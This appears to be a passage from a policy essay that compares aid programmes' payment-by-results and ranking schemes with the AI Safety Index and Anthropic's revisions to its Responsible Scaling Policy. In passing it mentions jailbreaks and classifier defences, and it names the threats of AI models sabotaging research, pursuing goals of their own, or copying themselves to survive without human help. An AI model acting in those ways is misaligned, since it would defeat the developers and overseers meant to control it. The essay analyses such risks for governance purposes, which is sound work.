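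These rules would have exposed Ethiopia's 50-point gap in 2010. But they would also have raised the question of which survey to believe, and two surveys in five years can't verify every annual payment. Fan and McQueston welcomed the rules but warned that they might uncover over-reporting without making countries' own data more accurate.

### Exams that could not measure progress

A payment measure can also fail when nobody falsifies anything. In Ethiopia, DFID based payments partly on the exam pass rate, which it used to measure educational quality. The rate changed in 2014/15 because the exam agency had altered how it calculated it statistically, and DFID paid more as a result. Clist points out the more fundamental problem that the pass rate should not improve even if students learn more. Ethiopia effectively grades these exams on a curve, so about the same share of students should pass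 each year.

In Rwanda, DFID agreed to the government's suggestion that part of the payment should depend on teachers' English. Teachers took a test, and teachers later took a different one under different conditions. DFID paid on the results even though a higher score could mean either better English or an easier test.

An auditor could have confirmed every exam result in both countries without noticing either problem. To find them, someone had to ask how the agencies constructed the scores and whether a score meant the same thing in both years. Supporters of Cash on Delivery had hoped the payments would encourage governments to improve their education data. Clist finds no evidence of this in the programmes he reviewed. Checks were usually separate exercises for the donor's benefit. Where donors relied on a country's standard data, as in Ethiopia and Rwanda, the quality of those data declined.

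### Kenya's missing pupils

Governments can be misled by inflated figures as well as produce them. Kenya abolished fees in government primary schools in 2003, and the education ministry's figures showed a large jump in enrolment. But two independent sets of household surveys showed no increase, as Justin Sandefur describes in the Center for Global Development's *Seeing Like a State in Africa* (2013).

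Head teachers supply the ministry's figures. When parents paid fees, a school gained no money by inventing pupils. After 2003, schools that reported more pupils received more funding and more teachers. Parents who answered a survey had no such reason to exaggerate. Some of the discrepancy may be innocent, because a child can register at a school and rarely attend, or register at two schools. But the same pattern appeared across 21 African countries, where the average gap between official and survey enrolment was 2.4 percentage points before governments abolished fees and grew by roughly 10 points afterwards.

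The ministry could easily have concluded that free schooling had brought in many new pupils. Morten Jerven, who studies African statistics, argues in *Evidence Based Policy or Policy Based Evidence?*, published in Humanity, that the only clearly established effect of the change was to leave Kenya's government without reliable evidence of how many children went to school. That is a little too strong, since the household surveys still existed. But national surveys are infrequent, and officials can't use them to identify which of about 20,000 government schools need textbooks or teachers. For that, the ministry depends on reports from the schools.

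Paying for reports doesn't always make them less accurate. Khan and Mustafi (2026), in *Time, incentives, and the integrity of frontline health data*, studied health workers who had to report household visits by a weekly deadline. The share of false reports rose from about one in ten on Monday to about two-thirds by Saturday. A steady payment for each reported visit reduced the number of false reports, and a larger reward for work early in the week led to more genuine visits. Many workers had apparently been inventing visits because they were running out of time, and the money gave them a reason to start sooner.

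## What do public scorecards change in those they grade?

A public scorecard can put pressure on an organisation without paying it anything. In aid, the best-studied example is the World Bank's Doing Business ranking. Governments around the world changed their laws in response to it, but it was a poor guide to how officials actually treated firms. The main safety scorecard for AI labs dates only from 2024. Some labs now disclose more than they did then, but there is much less evidence that they test or control their models better. Other pressures could also explain much of the change.

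### The race up the Doing Business ranking

In 2002 the World Bank began publishing figures on the time and cost of complying with business regulations, such as those for registering a company. In 2006 it started ranking every country it covered. Bank staff had explained in 2005 that politicians and journalists could easily understand a single rank, and that "once you start keeping score everyone wants to win". With few exceptions, a country ranked higher if its rules took less time or money to follow. The index did not measure whether those rules protected workers or the public.

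*The Power of Ranking* (Doshi, Kelley and Simmons 2019) shows how seriously governments took the World Bank's Ease of Doing Business index. Within a year, Algeria, Malawi, Mali and others had asked the Bank for advice on raising their rank. In 2016, senior officials from 26 countries discussed the index in the English-language press, and half of these countries had publicly committed to a target. Indonesia's president wanted his country to rise from 109th to 40th. Vladimir Putin had decreed that Russia should reach 20th place by 2018.

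By 2015 more than 50 governments had committees that used the index to plan reforms. Between 2007 and 2014 these countries made an average of 2.7 relevant reforms a year, compared with 1.2 elsewhere. They also gained about 1.03 places per reform, while other countries gained 0.55, which suggests that the committees chose reforms with the ranking in mind. But governments keen on reform may have been more likely to set up a committee. Nobody has a record of when each committee began, so some of the reforms may have come before the committees.

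Doshi and her colleagues' attempt to isolate the effect of publishing the ranks gave a weaker result.

Researchers compared the cost, days, procedures and minimum capital needed to start a business in 134 countries before and after 2006. All four were lower afterwards than earlier figures predicted, but they had already been falling. After allowing for a steady trend, the researchers found a break only in cost (about 5 per cent) and procedures (about 2 per cent), and neither estimate was significant at the 5 per cent level. The World Bank had introduced its publicity in stages, which makes a sharp break hard to detect. Officials' statements and actions are better evidence that the ranking mattered.

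Many officials believed a good rank would attract investors. To test this, Doshi and colleagues described an unnamed emerging economy to 150 American investment professionals, giving it a rank of 30, a rank of 130 or no rank. On a seven-point scale, those who saw 130 were about one point less willing to recommend investing than those who saw no rank, while a rank of 30 made almost no difference. The penalty for a bad rank shrank to about 0.6 points, and was no longer clearly significant, when the researchers controlled for the investors' experience, strategy and other characteristics. The country was imaginary and no real money was involved, but the experiment suggests that a scorecard may work more by embarrassing low scorers than by rewarding high scorers.

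### Laws changed more than practice

India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, made the World Bank's Doing Business ranking central to his economic programme. His government drew up 46 proposals that closely followed the ranking's components, gave the states a 98-point plan and ranked them on compliance. Indian officials also lobbied the Bank's team for a better score. When India rose 30 places and entered the top hundred for the first time, Modi gave a major speech about it. The opposition leader Rahul Gandhi replied that the government should ask Indians whether doing business had become easier.

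The question was reasonable because the index mostly measured formal rules. Doshi and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Mary Hallward-Driemeier and Lant Pritchett, who compared the index with surveys of firms and found the two largely unrelated. Some firms in countries ranked poorly for construction permits got them faster than firms in better-ranked countries. A government could therefore pass a genuine reform and rise in the ranking while builders waited as long as before.

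The reforms were real, so this case is closer to USAID's training sessions in South Africa than to Gavi's inflated vaccination counts. Critics accused Georgia of gaming the index, but Doshi and colleagues looked for gaming in several ways and found no systematic evidence of it, although countries often began with the easier reforms. The researchers did not assess whether the reforms were good.

For some poor countries, a better score could also bring money. America's Millennium Challenge Corporation used parts of Doing Business, including its figures on starting a business, to choose which governments to support. This made the corporation's own country scorecards more like payment by results than like a league table. The grants also make it harder to isolate the effect of publicity. The corporation began work in 2004, two years before the full ranking appeared, and Doshi and colleagues' before-and-after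 comparison does not control for its grants. Some governments that seemed to be responding to the ranking may therefore have been trying to win aid.

### Pressure on the scorekeeper

Governments that disliked their scores could also try to change the index. After criticism from trade unions and the International Labour Organization, the Bank removed the components on labour rules. China pressed it to drop the rankings, and a formal review in 2013 recommended doing so, but the Bank kept them. In January 2018 its chief economist, Paul Romer, told the Wall Street Journal that the Bank had manipulated the rankings to the disadvantage of Chile's socialist government. He then retracted the claim. Sandefur and Wadhwa, in *Chart of the Week #3*, thought the claim probably wasn't credible, but they didn't find the Doing Business numbers credible either.

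Better-documented allegations ended Doing Business. In September 2021 the World Bank's board published an outside investigation of the 2018 and 2020 editions (*Statement on Release of Investigation into Data Irregularities in Doing Business*, 2021). The law firm WilmerHale found irregularities in the data for China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan, according to NorvanReports' *World Bank Group to discontinue ‘Doing Business’ report*. Devex's *World Bank scraps Doing Business rankings due to data irregularities* reports that the investigators reviewed some 80,000 documents. They concluded that the office of Jim Kim, then the Bank's president, had pressed for changes to the method that would raise China's score.

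Kristalina Georgieva, by then head of the International Monetary Fund, rejected the findings about her role in the 2018 edition. According to an article on the LSE blog, the investigators also strongly criticised Simeon Djankov, one of the project's three founders, over the 2020 data. The World Bank (2021) discontinued the report on the day the investigation came out.

In the vaccination scheme, the people who stood to gain from a figure also supplied it, whereas the weak point in the Doing Business ranking was the World Bank, which compiled it. Conversable Economist's *The World Bank Kills Its Doing Business Report* (2021) describes Bank insiders, under pressure from governments, pushing researchers to change their findings. Governments would have had little reason to apply that pressure if nobody had cared about the ranking.

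### How the AI Safety Index works

The Future of Life Institute hopes its AI Safety Index will create "reputational pressure" to offset the commercial rewards for neglecting safety. The summer 2026 edition groups its 37 indicators into six domains.

| Domain | Indicators | Example of what reviewers consider | Best grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Whether outsiders test a model before release | C+ |
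| Current harms | 9 | Scores on safety benchmarks | B- |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | Whether risk thresholds are measurable | B- |
| Existential safety | 4 | Plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | Protection for whistleblowers | B |
| Information sharing | 10 | Whether a company publishes the standing instructions it gives its models | B+ |

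Each of the six domains counts for a sixth of the overall score, however many indicators it contains. The seven reviewers grade whole domains, giving each indicator whatever weight they think it deserves, and not every reviewer grades every domain. The institute averages their grades within each domain and then averages the six domain scores. Information sharing has ten indicators and existential safety has four, so if reviewers weighed all the indicators in a domain equally, one on existential safety would count for 1/24 of the overall score and one on information sharing for 1/60.

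Even so, disclosure affects more than a sixth of the score. Indicators in other domains cover how openly a company describes its testing methods and whether its whistleblowing policy is public. Reviewers also rely mostly on what companies publish or tell the Future of Life Institute. The institute acknowledges that it often can't distinguish poor transparency from poor practice and has to assume companies' official reports are truthful. It has no direct measure of how much labs invest in protecting their models from theft, because they rarely reveal this.

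Some of the information-sharing indicators require little work. One records whether a company answered the institute's own survey, and others record whether it signed certain voluntary commitments. Another records whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be made safe. The institute lists that statement among its projects on the same page as its press release, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025). A company can thus lose credit for disagreeing with the organisation that grades it, even though that disagreement has little to do with how much information the company shares.

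Suppose xAI published enough to raise its information-sharing grade from D to B and changed nothing else, including how it tests and guards its models. Its overall score would rise from 0.65 to 0.98, which would lift it from an F to a D- and move it past Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

The Future of Life Institute also tells each company how to improve its scores with "relatively modest effort". Some of this advice is easy to follow. In winter 2025 it told Meta to complete the survey and sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Other advice would be harder to follow, such as the 2026 recommendation that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override the company's safety advisers.

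The reviewers' discretion makes the index harder to game than Doing Business. A reform committee could work out which new law would raise its country's ranking the most, but a lab can't know how much a reviewer will care about a particular document. Reviewers can also consider how a company behaves. They thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable on paper, but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which restricts criticism of the company. The disadvantage is that a change in reviewers may change a lab's score.

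### Scores from 2024 to 2026

The first edition, the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), covered six companies. Anthropic came first with a C, according to *AI Safety Alert*, a United Nations University commentary. The table shows overall scores out of 4.3 for the three editions since then.

| Company | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
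| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | – | – | 0.33 |

Most of these score changes are too small to mean much. Between editions, the number of indicators grew from 33 to 35 and then 37, while the panel went from six reviewers to eight and then seven. DeepSeek's score almost tripled and then fell by more than half, although the company answered none of the three surveys and never published a safety framework. The only progress the institute noted for DeepSeek in winter 2025 was that its employees had become more outspoken about risk and that it had contributed to standards. OpenAI's score fell by 0.03 between the last two editions, which lowered its letter grade from C+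 to C in the 2026 scorecard, though the grade is still C+ in the accompanying text.

The fall in xAI's score is larger and easier to explain. Reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team, and the company stopped answering the survey. Its governance grade fell from a D in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) to an F.

### What labs disclosed and what they did

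Three of seven companies answered the survey in summer 2025, five of eight that winter and five of nine in summer 2026. Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined in the winter edition, which listed their answers as progress. In summer 2026, Meta joined after the institute had urged it to, while xAI, which had answered every earlier survey, dropped out. Axios reports that Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral also did not respond that summer. Participation has risen since summer 2025, but mostly among companies that already scored fairly well.

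The advice that the Future of Life Institute gave in summer 2025 provides a rough test of how companies responded over the following year.

| Advice in summer 2025 | Position in summer 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI should publish their full whistleblowing policies | Anthropic has done so. Google DeepMind and Meta have shared some details. xAI has not published one. |
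| Meta and xAI should assess risks more thoroughly | Meta has run more tests. One reviewer found "gaping holes" in xAI's. |
| xAI should strengthen its draft safety framework | xAI has published a framework, but it does not say who makes decisions. |
| Zhipu AI and DeepSeek should publish safety frameworks | Neither has done so. |
| Every company should publish a first concrete plan for controlling human-level or more capable AI | Reviewers found no explicit strategy even at the three leading companies. |

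Anthropic's whistleblowing policy is the clearest case of a company doing what the institute asked. In summer 2025 OpenAI was the only company that had published its policy in full, and the institute told Anthropic to match it. By winter Anthropic had shared more details through the survey and promised a public version, which it had released by the following summer. The timing is consistent with the index having helped, but doesn't prove it. OpenAI had published its own policy only after journalists revealed that it contained very restrictive terms, so bad publicity can get a policy published even without a scorecard.

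New laws are another possible cause. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated their safety frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union approached. Labs also face ratings other than the AI Safety Index. SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in risk management, rates their safety frameworks. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how open developers are about their models, came out in October 2023 and May 2024, before the first AI Safety Index, so any later improvement could owe something to both indexes.

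Changes in practice are harder to find. Meta's additional testing is one, but human uplift trials became rarer among the flagship models under review while labs were publishing more documents. These trials measure how much a model helps people do something dangerous, in this case related to biological weapons, and they give more direct evidence of risk than a written test. In summer 2025, reviewers praised Anthropic as the only company to have run one on its flagship model. A year later, none of the nine companies had run one on the flagship models that the institute assessed, though some may have tested other models this way.

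Outside scrutiny also remained weak. Reviewers in 2026 found almost no company obtained a genuinely independent review of its safety tests, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind paid some of their outside testers. Among the companies with whistleblowing policies, even the best scored at or near zero for how they investigate complaints and check that the whistleblowing system works. Reviewers also thought OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta fell short of their own policies in how they had handled dissent.

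Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes something similar in the wider industry. More organisations are adopting responsible AI policies, but progress is uneven and has not kept pace with their deployment of AI.

### Have labs gamed their grades?

A lab could raise its grade by signing pledges it doesn't intend to act on, or by publishing a long policy that changes nothing. In 2026 DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral had no safety framework, but reviewers gave some of them a little credit in that domain for having signed relevant commitments. One reviewer dismissed these commitments as "generic and used only as a reference". None of the four scored above a D- for its framework. There is no evidence that any of them signed to improve its grade, whereas officials who wanted to climb the Doing Business ranking often said so in public.

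A more immediate problem is that companies can avoid criticism by withholding information. OpenAI was the only company to disclose how its outside testing related to its internal use of new models. Outsiders finished testing only after a period of broad use inside the company, and the institute now recommends that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use earlier. Companies that said nothing about this avoided the criticism, even if they did the same or worse. OpenAI still shared the top grade for risk assessment, so the disclosure evidently didn't hurt it much overall. But a lab with something more embarrassing to reveal might reasonably withhold it and accept a poor mark for transparency.

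A lab could also give false answers, and the institute says it can't independently verify what companies tell it. Its reports identify no case of a company giving false answers to raise its grade, so for now deliberate gaming of the AI Safety Index remains a plausible prediction. Labs are already disclosing more, however, with little matching change in practice.

### What the grades can reveal

The best argument for the index is that it gives outsiders information they would otherwise lack. Google DeepMind and Meta supplied details of their whistleblowing arrangements through the survey, and the institute publishes companies' answers in full. In 2026 it also began asking about labs' financial and governance ties to their outside testers. Legislators and journalists can use these answers even if they disagree with the grades.

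Repeated editions also make it harder for a company to abandon a promise quietly. The institute keeps most of its indicators the same from one edition to the next, and its 2026 reviewers drew attention to the weakened pledges to pause development. The grades reflected this retreat poorly. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", yet the company's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B-. Reviewers considered its framework the most detailed of the five published, and one grade had to cover both the quality of the document and the promise Anthropic had removed from it.

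## What did safety commitments do inside AI labs?

Anthropic's promise to pause was part of the first safety framework that any AI company published. Between 2023 and 2026, that framework led Anthropic to build better defences against misuse of its models. There is no sign that it ever made the company pause, and Anthropic changed several thresholds and standards as its models improved. Holden Karnofsky, who led the largest revision, argues that the old commitments were distorting the company's safety work. His account fits much of what happened in aid, but he is an insider defending his own decision, and the revision released Anthropic from a promise that could have cost it a great deal.

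### The promise to pause

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely modeled on the biosafety levels that the US government uses for dangerous pathogens. The policy defined a catastrophe as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Level 1 systems, such as a chess program, posed no risk of one. Level 2 covered the chatbots of 2023. A model reached level 3 if it made catastrophic misuse substantially more likely than search engines and textbooks already did, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks testing whether it could copy itself and survive without human help.

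Before training a level 3 model, Anthropic had to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) well enough that criminals would be unlikely to steal them and theft would be expensive even for a state. Before the company released the model, expert testers had to look for a risk of catastrophe and find none. If its models became too capable for its safeguards, Anthropic would "pause the scaling" or delay the release. It left level 4 undefined but promised to define the tests for it before training any level 3 model.

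In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a submission to the British government, Anthropic called the pause perhaps the "most notable aspect" of its policy. Under the policy, Anthropic also could not justify having dangerous models by pointing out that other companies had them.

However, the commitment had an exception that widened over time, according to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment for the research organisation GovAI. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, required only that a rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the danger and press the US government to regulate. Yet the opening of Anthropic's *Responsible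 Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards, which made the promise look firmer than it was to anyone who read no further.

### What changed inside Anthropic

Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023, before he joined Anthropic. On the day the company released version 3.0, he published a long account of what the earlier versions had done. He had pushed for the change for about a year, and he has a financial interest in the company through his wife. But he also took part in the decisions he describes, and he includes several that reflect poorly on a policy he helped invent.

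Karnofsky is most positive about resistance to jailbreaks, ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Level 3 required Anthropic to make it hard for people to get help with chemical and biological weapons. Researchers built classifiers, separate models that screen requests and answers. He says the researchers prioritized this work largely because of the policy.

Besides building the classifiers, engineers had to run them in live products without making the products too slow or expensive. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers had blocked, and decide who deserved an exemption. Companies that resold access to Anthropic's models had to apply the same rules. These people had different managers and disagreed about what was dangerous. Karnofsky thinks that a public goal with the leadership's backing got them to cooperate when they would otherwise have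 followed their own priorities. He doesn't doubt that the policy produced this effort, but he is unsure whether such narrow protection was worth so much work.

Anthropic (2026) also credits the policy with these defences in its official explanation of version 3.0. The company switched on the level 3 safeguards in May 2025, when it could no longer show that the risk from its models was low, although it had no firm evidence that it was high. A working defence is much closer to the real goal than a published document, even if nobody knows how many attacks it has prevented.

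The effect on security was more mixed. The policy led Anthropic to build up its security work faster, but much of the effort went into a few measures against the theft of model weights. The most prominent was a limit on how quickly data could leave the company's systems, which makes a very large file slow to steal. Karnofsky considers this a reasonable bet, but he worries that Anthropic neglected the many small, dull improvements that protect against a wider range of attacks. Such neglect is what the multitask model predicts when only one of two tasks has a public standard. He gives no figures, though, so we can't tell from his account how much general security suffered.

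### Pressure on the threshold

The higher thresholds caused a different problem. Anthropic's leaders thought their models might well cross them within two years. The matching safeguards would probably have had to withstand attacks by states, and Karnofsky saw no way to achieve that in time without stopping development, perhaps for years. Declaring that a model had crossed one of these thresholds could do the company enormous damage.

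He describes heavy pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities, or that safeguards were on track to be good enough. He doesn't think this pressure led Anthropic to make an unreasonable call. His account is better evidence of the pressure than of whether the calls were reasonable. An insider can tell that colleagues want a particular answer, but a group that wants an answer may also find weak arguments for it convincing. Researchers could compare the vaccination scheme's official reports with household surveys, but nobody has an equivalent second source for Anthropic's judgements.

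The public record supports him a little. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". Crossing the threshold would have obliged the company to explain how it was dealing with the risk that a model might pursue goals of its own. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway. It had also switched on the level 3 safeguards without being sure they were necessary. In both cases Anthropic could be cautious without a long pause, so neither shows what it would have done if caution had required one.

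Karnofsky says that the threat of a pause did little to motivate staff, who worked mainly to avoid embarrassment and their leaders' displeasure, but that it did distort their assessment of risk. These claims are compatible because staff could meet the level 3 standard by working on the safeguards, but the higher safeguards were out of reach. At those levels, only the assessment could prevent a pause. This fits Clist's condition about the recipient's control over the measure.

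### Standards that moved

Anthropic had been revising its policy long before version 3.0. In October 2024 it reviewed its first year under the policy and reported several lapses. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late, and some of its tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Anthropic concluded that testing every three months had led teams to test often instead of well, a small, believable case of goal displacement that the company reported voluntarily. It extended the interval to six months, which also made deadlines like the one it had missed easier to meet.

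In the same revision, Anthropic downgraded the threshold for autonomous abilities to a "checkpoint". Reaching it would trigger more tests and faster preparation but would not automatically require stronger safeguards, because Anthropic no longer thought these abilities justified level 3. In March 2025 the company dropped its promise to define the tests for each level before building models at the level below, and promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

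The change of 14 May 2025 is harder to judge. The level 3 security standard already did not require protection against highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. The new version excluded every sophisticated insider and every insider compromised by a state, so the standard no longer had to stop a skilled employee from stealing the weights. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the company's reasons in its changelog. The biological threat at this level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft, and few employees would be capable of the theft anyway. For automated AI research, the main danger was sabotage by the AI system itself, which does not require anyone to steal it.

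Anthropic published these reasons, and they are coherent, but it narrowed the standard in the same month that it declared the level 3 safeguards active. Karnofsky reports that staff had disagreed about what the standard meant. Some thought it required protection against sophisticated employees with authorised access to the weights, which he thinks was unrealistic in the time available. He also thinks Anthropic would probably have met the easier standard even without its prominent limits on outgoing data. If he is right, the only version of the standard that Anthropic could have met in time required little security beyond what it already had.

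Anthropic's case resembles DFID's exam payments in Rwanda, where teachers took a different test the second time. It differs from Gavi's inflated vaccination counts because Anthropic reported no false figure. When a lab announces that it meets a revised standard, readers can't tell from the announcement whether the lab has become safer or the standard has become easier.

### What version 3.0 replaced

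On 24 February 2026, Anthropic separated what it would do itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) presents the stricter, industry-wide measures as recommendations that the company "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

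| | Before | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are not ready | Pause or delay, unless rivals lack equivalent safeguards | No general promise to pause |
| Protection of weights against theft by states | Required at higher thresholds | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Lowest threshold for automated AI research | A model can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher | A model can compress two years of AI progress into one |
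| Regular reporting | Reports on capabilities and on safeguards | Risk Reports every three to six months, which also cover some models in internal use |
| Plans for future safeguards | Higher levels, mostly undefined | A public Roadmap of non-binding goals, most with dates |

Williams and Freund describe this as a change of starting point. Anthropic used to start from a high level of protection and could lower it if rivals did not match it. Now it starts from a lower level and will go higher if rivals do, or if it has a clear lead. Existing protections remain. The company still promises to delay development if it has, or will soon have, an extremely capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It also promises to delay if every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures and Anthropic's are worse. Anthropic warns that it will often know too little about its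 rivals to tell whether either condition applies.

Anthropic dropped the entry-level researcher threshold two weeks after admitting how hard it was to rule out that a model had crossed it. The practical loss may be small, since Risk Reports can cover much of what the company would have had to explain. But Anthropic replaced a threshold that a model might soon have crossed with one that was further off.

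Anthropic has since redefined the new threshold twice. In April it specified that the threshold referred to the overall pace of AI progress, not the productivity of researchers. In the policy's example, computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a ninefold improvement in total. Doubling that pace means fitting two such years into one, which gives an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9).

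In July Anthropic added that the threshold would not count as crossed if AI tools only made up for a slowdown from other causes. Suppose that progress would have fallen to threefold a year without AI tools, but stays at ninefold because of them. The tools have doubled the rate, because two years of threefold progress (3 × 3) now happen in one, but the model has not crossed the threshold. Anthropic's reason is that the threshold should capture the start of runaway self-improvement, not a steady trend. It concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

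In May, Anthropic rewrote its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons, making one part harder to meet and another easier. A model now has to be able to replace scarce, world-leading specialists, rather than just give significant help to an expert-backed team. But the weapon now only has to be capable of harm comparable to COVID-19, whereas the earlier text required far greater harm. Anthropic's policy page still listed the July version of the policy as current on 2 December 2026 (Anthropic 2026).

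### Goals that Anthropic could meet

Karnofsky concluded that a public goal works best when it is ambitious but achievable. Anthropic sets such goals and reports on them in its Frontier Safety Roadmap (2026). It also keeps the original wording of past goals in *Previous goals* (2026), so outsiders can check what it promised.

| Goal set in February 2026 | Deadline | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Choose and begin one to three "moonshot" security projects | 1 April | Anthropic began two |
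| Write an internal report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April | Finished on 29 March, with no follow-up goal |
| Publish policy proposals for managing AI risk | 1 July | Anthropic declared the goal met on 8 July |
| Test and train models more systematically against the company's published principles for them | 1 October | Retired on 19 October, with an admitted shortfall |
| Find jailbreaks at least as well as outside bounty hunters do | 1 January 2027 | Completed in October |

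The first goal is the clearest example of an output. On 2 April Anthropic reported that it had met the goal of launching research projects by "selecting and beginning work on two projects". This showed that work had started, much as USAID's attendance counts showed that training had taken place. The goal was not very ambitious, since Anthropic had said in February that it was highly confident it would meet it. But the company described it as a first step and replaced it with more specific goals.

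One of those goals was to work out by 15 May what an extremely secure research environment would need. Anthropic postponed it to the end of September so that staff could improve security across the company. Karnofsky feared the old policy had crowded out this kind of dull work, so flexibility probably helped here. By October the company had built prototypes for both projects, but it had not focused on the physical security controls in the original plan.

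The jailbreak goal was much closer to an outcome. Anthropic built an automated system and compared it with the best submissions from people who had earned rewards for breaking its biological weapons classifiers. Across eight questions and three generations of classifier, the system won 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied the other. It took a day or two, while the human contests had taken weeks or months. Anthropic ran and judged the comparisons itself, but the target was a level of performance that it could have failed to reach.

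Under the goal it retired, Anthropic had promised to search thoroughly for flaws in its own evidence that its models behave well. It did some of this work, "though not as extensively as we had intended". It also stopped routinely checking samples of training data because the checks found nothing that existing reviews had missed. An organisation that cared only about looking successful could have declared the goal met. However, missing the goal had no obvious consequence, and the company is still considering what should replace it.

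### Broken promise or honest correction?

The prominent critics' main complaint was that people had relied on Anthropic's promise to pause under certain conditions. Few of them wanted the company to pause just because the old policy required it. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a long critique by Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the industry closely, collects the evidence. When someone complained that the 2023 policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read the policy. Oliver Habryka, another critic, says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company.

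Anthropic's defenders concede part of this. Drake Thomas, an employee who prefers the new version, wrote that much of the original text and many colleagues' statements made the commitments seem far more ironclad than they proved to be, and that this deserved criticism. Karnofsky accepts that the company was responsible for the impression but points out that it had always reserved the right to revise the policy. Habryka thinks Anthropic was right to abandon the old policy because it was unworkable, but should still be held accountable for breaking a promise.

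Mowshowitz credits the company with announcing the change before it had to act on it, but objects to its continued use of the word "commitment". In a follow-up post, he argues that "almost no meaningful commitments" about releasing models remain. The AI Safety Index's reviewers also accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta of "moving the goalposts", Axios reports. Chris Painter of METR liked the new emphasis on public reporting but worried that, without fixed thresholds, danger could rise gradually without ever setting off an alarm.

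Williams and Freund disliked the update at first but came to view it more favourably as they studied it. In their view, Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise and pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the promise but use the exception, which would give it a reason to play down how much risk it was adding. Or it could drop the promise, explain why and report more. They prefer the last, partly because they had never thought a pause likely. But they note that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. They also think it could have promised more without giving up much, such as minimum staffing for the Roadmap's goals or board approval before releasing the most capable models.

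Karnofsky also treats the lack of public support for slowing AI as a fact that Anthropic has to work around. I.M.J. McInnis, a forum commenter whom Mowshowitz quotes, objected that AI companies influence how much support there is, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had often used his essays to dismiss the idea of a pause. Williams and Freund make a milder version of the same point, arguing that if acting alone would put any company at too great a disadvantage, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation.

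Anthropic has since moved some way towards its critics. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei called in September for a slower race towards superintelligence. In October the company gave itself until January 2027 to publish proposals for governing the pace of AI development, or explain why it would not. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts Amodei's reply that same month to the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin, who had listed version 3.0 among Anthropic's failings. Amodei defended the changes as necessary flexibility and pointed to safety measures that had cost the company money, including its strict biological safeguards.

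### Distortion or competition?

Anthropic and Karnofsky give two reasons for dropping the pause, and these support different remedies. One is that a vague threshold with a ruinous penalty distorts the assessment of whether a model has crossed it. Clist and Verschoor advised weakening the reward attached to a poor measure, and a threshold that Anthropic itself struggled to define is a poor measure, so the aid evidence supports removing an automatic pause. It equally supports letting someone other than the company decide whether a model has crossed the threshold, a remedy that version 3.0 mostly put off. Anthropic recently took a step in that direction when it began to give a team from METR the kind of access that employees have, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

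The competition argument would apply even if the tests were perfect. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The policy gives this as the reason for separating the company's plans from its recommendations. Karnofsky also thinks a unilateral pause would currently be a mistake on its merits, because other developers would treat it as an opportunity and the public would see it as a false alarm.

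Distortion therefore justified redesigning the policy, but the justification for removing the promise was competition. The competition argument is convenient for a company in a race. It could still be correct, since a pause by one lab might only put less careful rivals ahead. But outsiders can't check it, and any lab could make the same argument at any level of danger.

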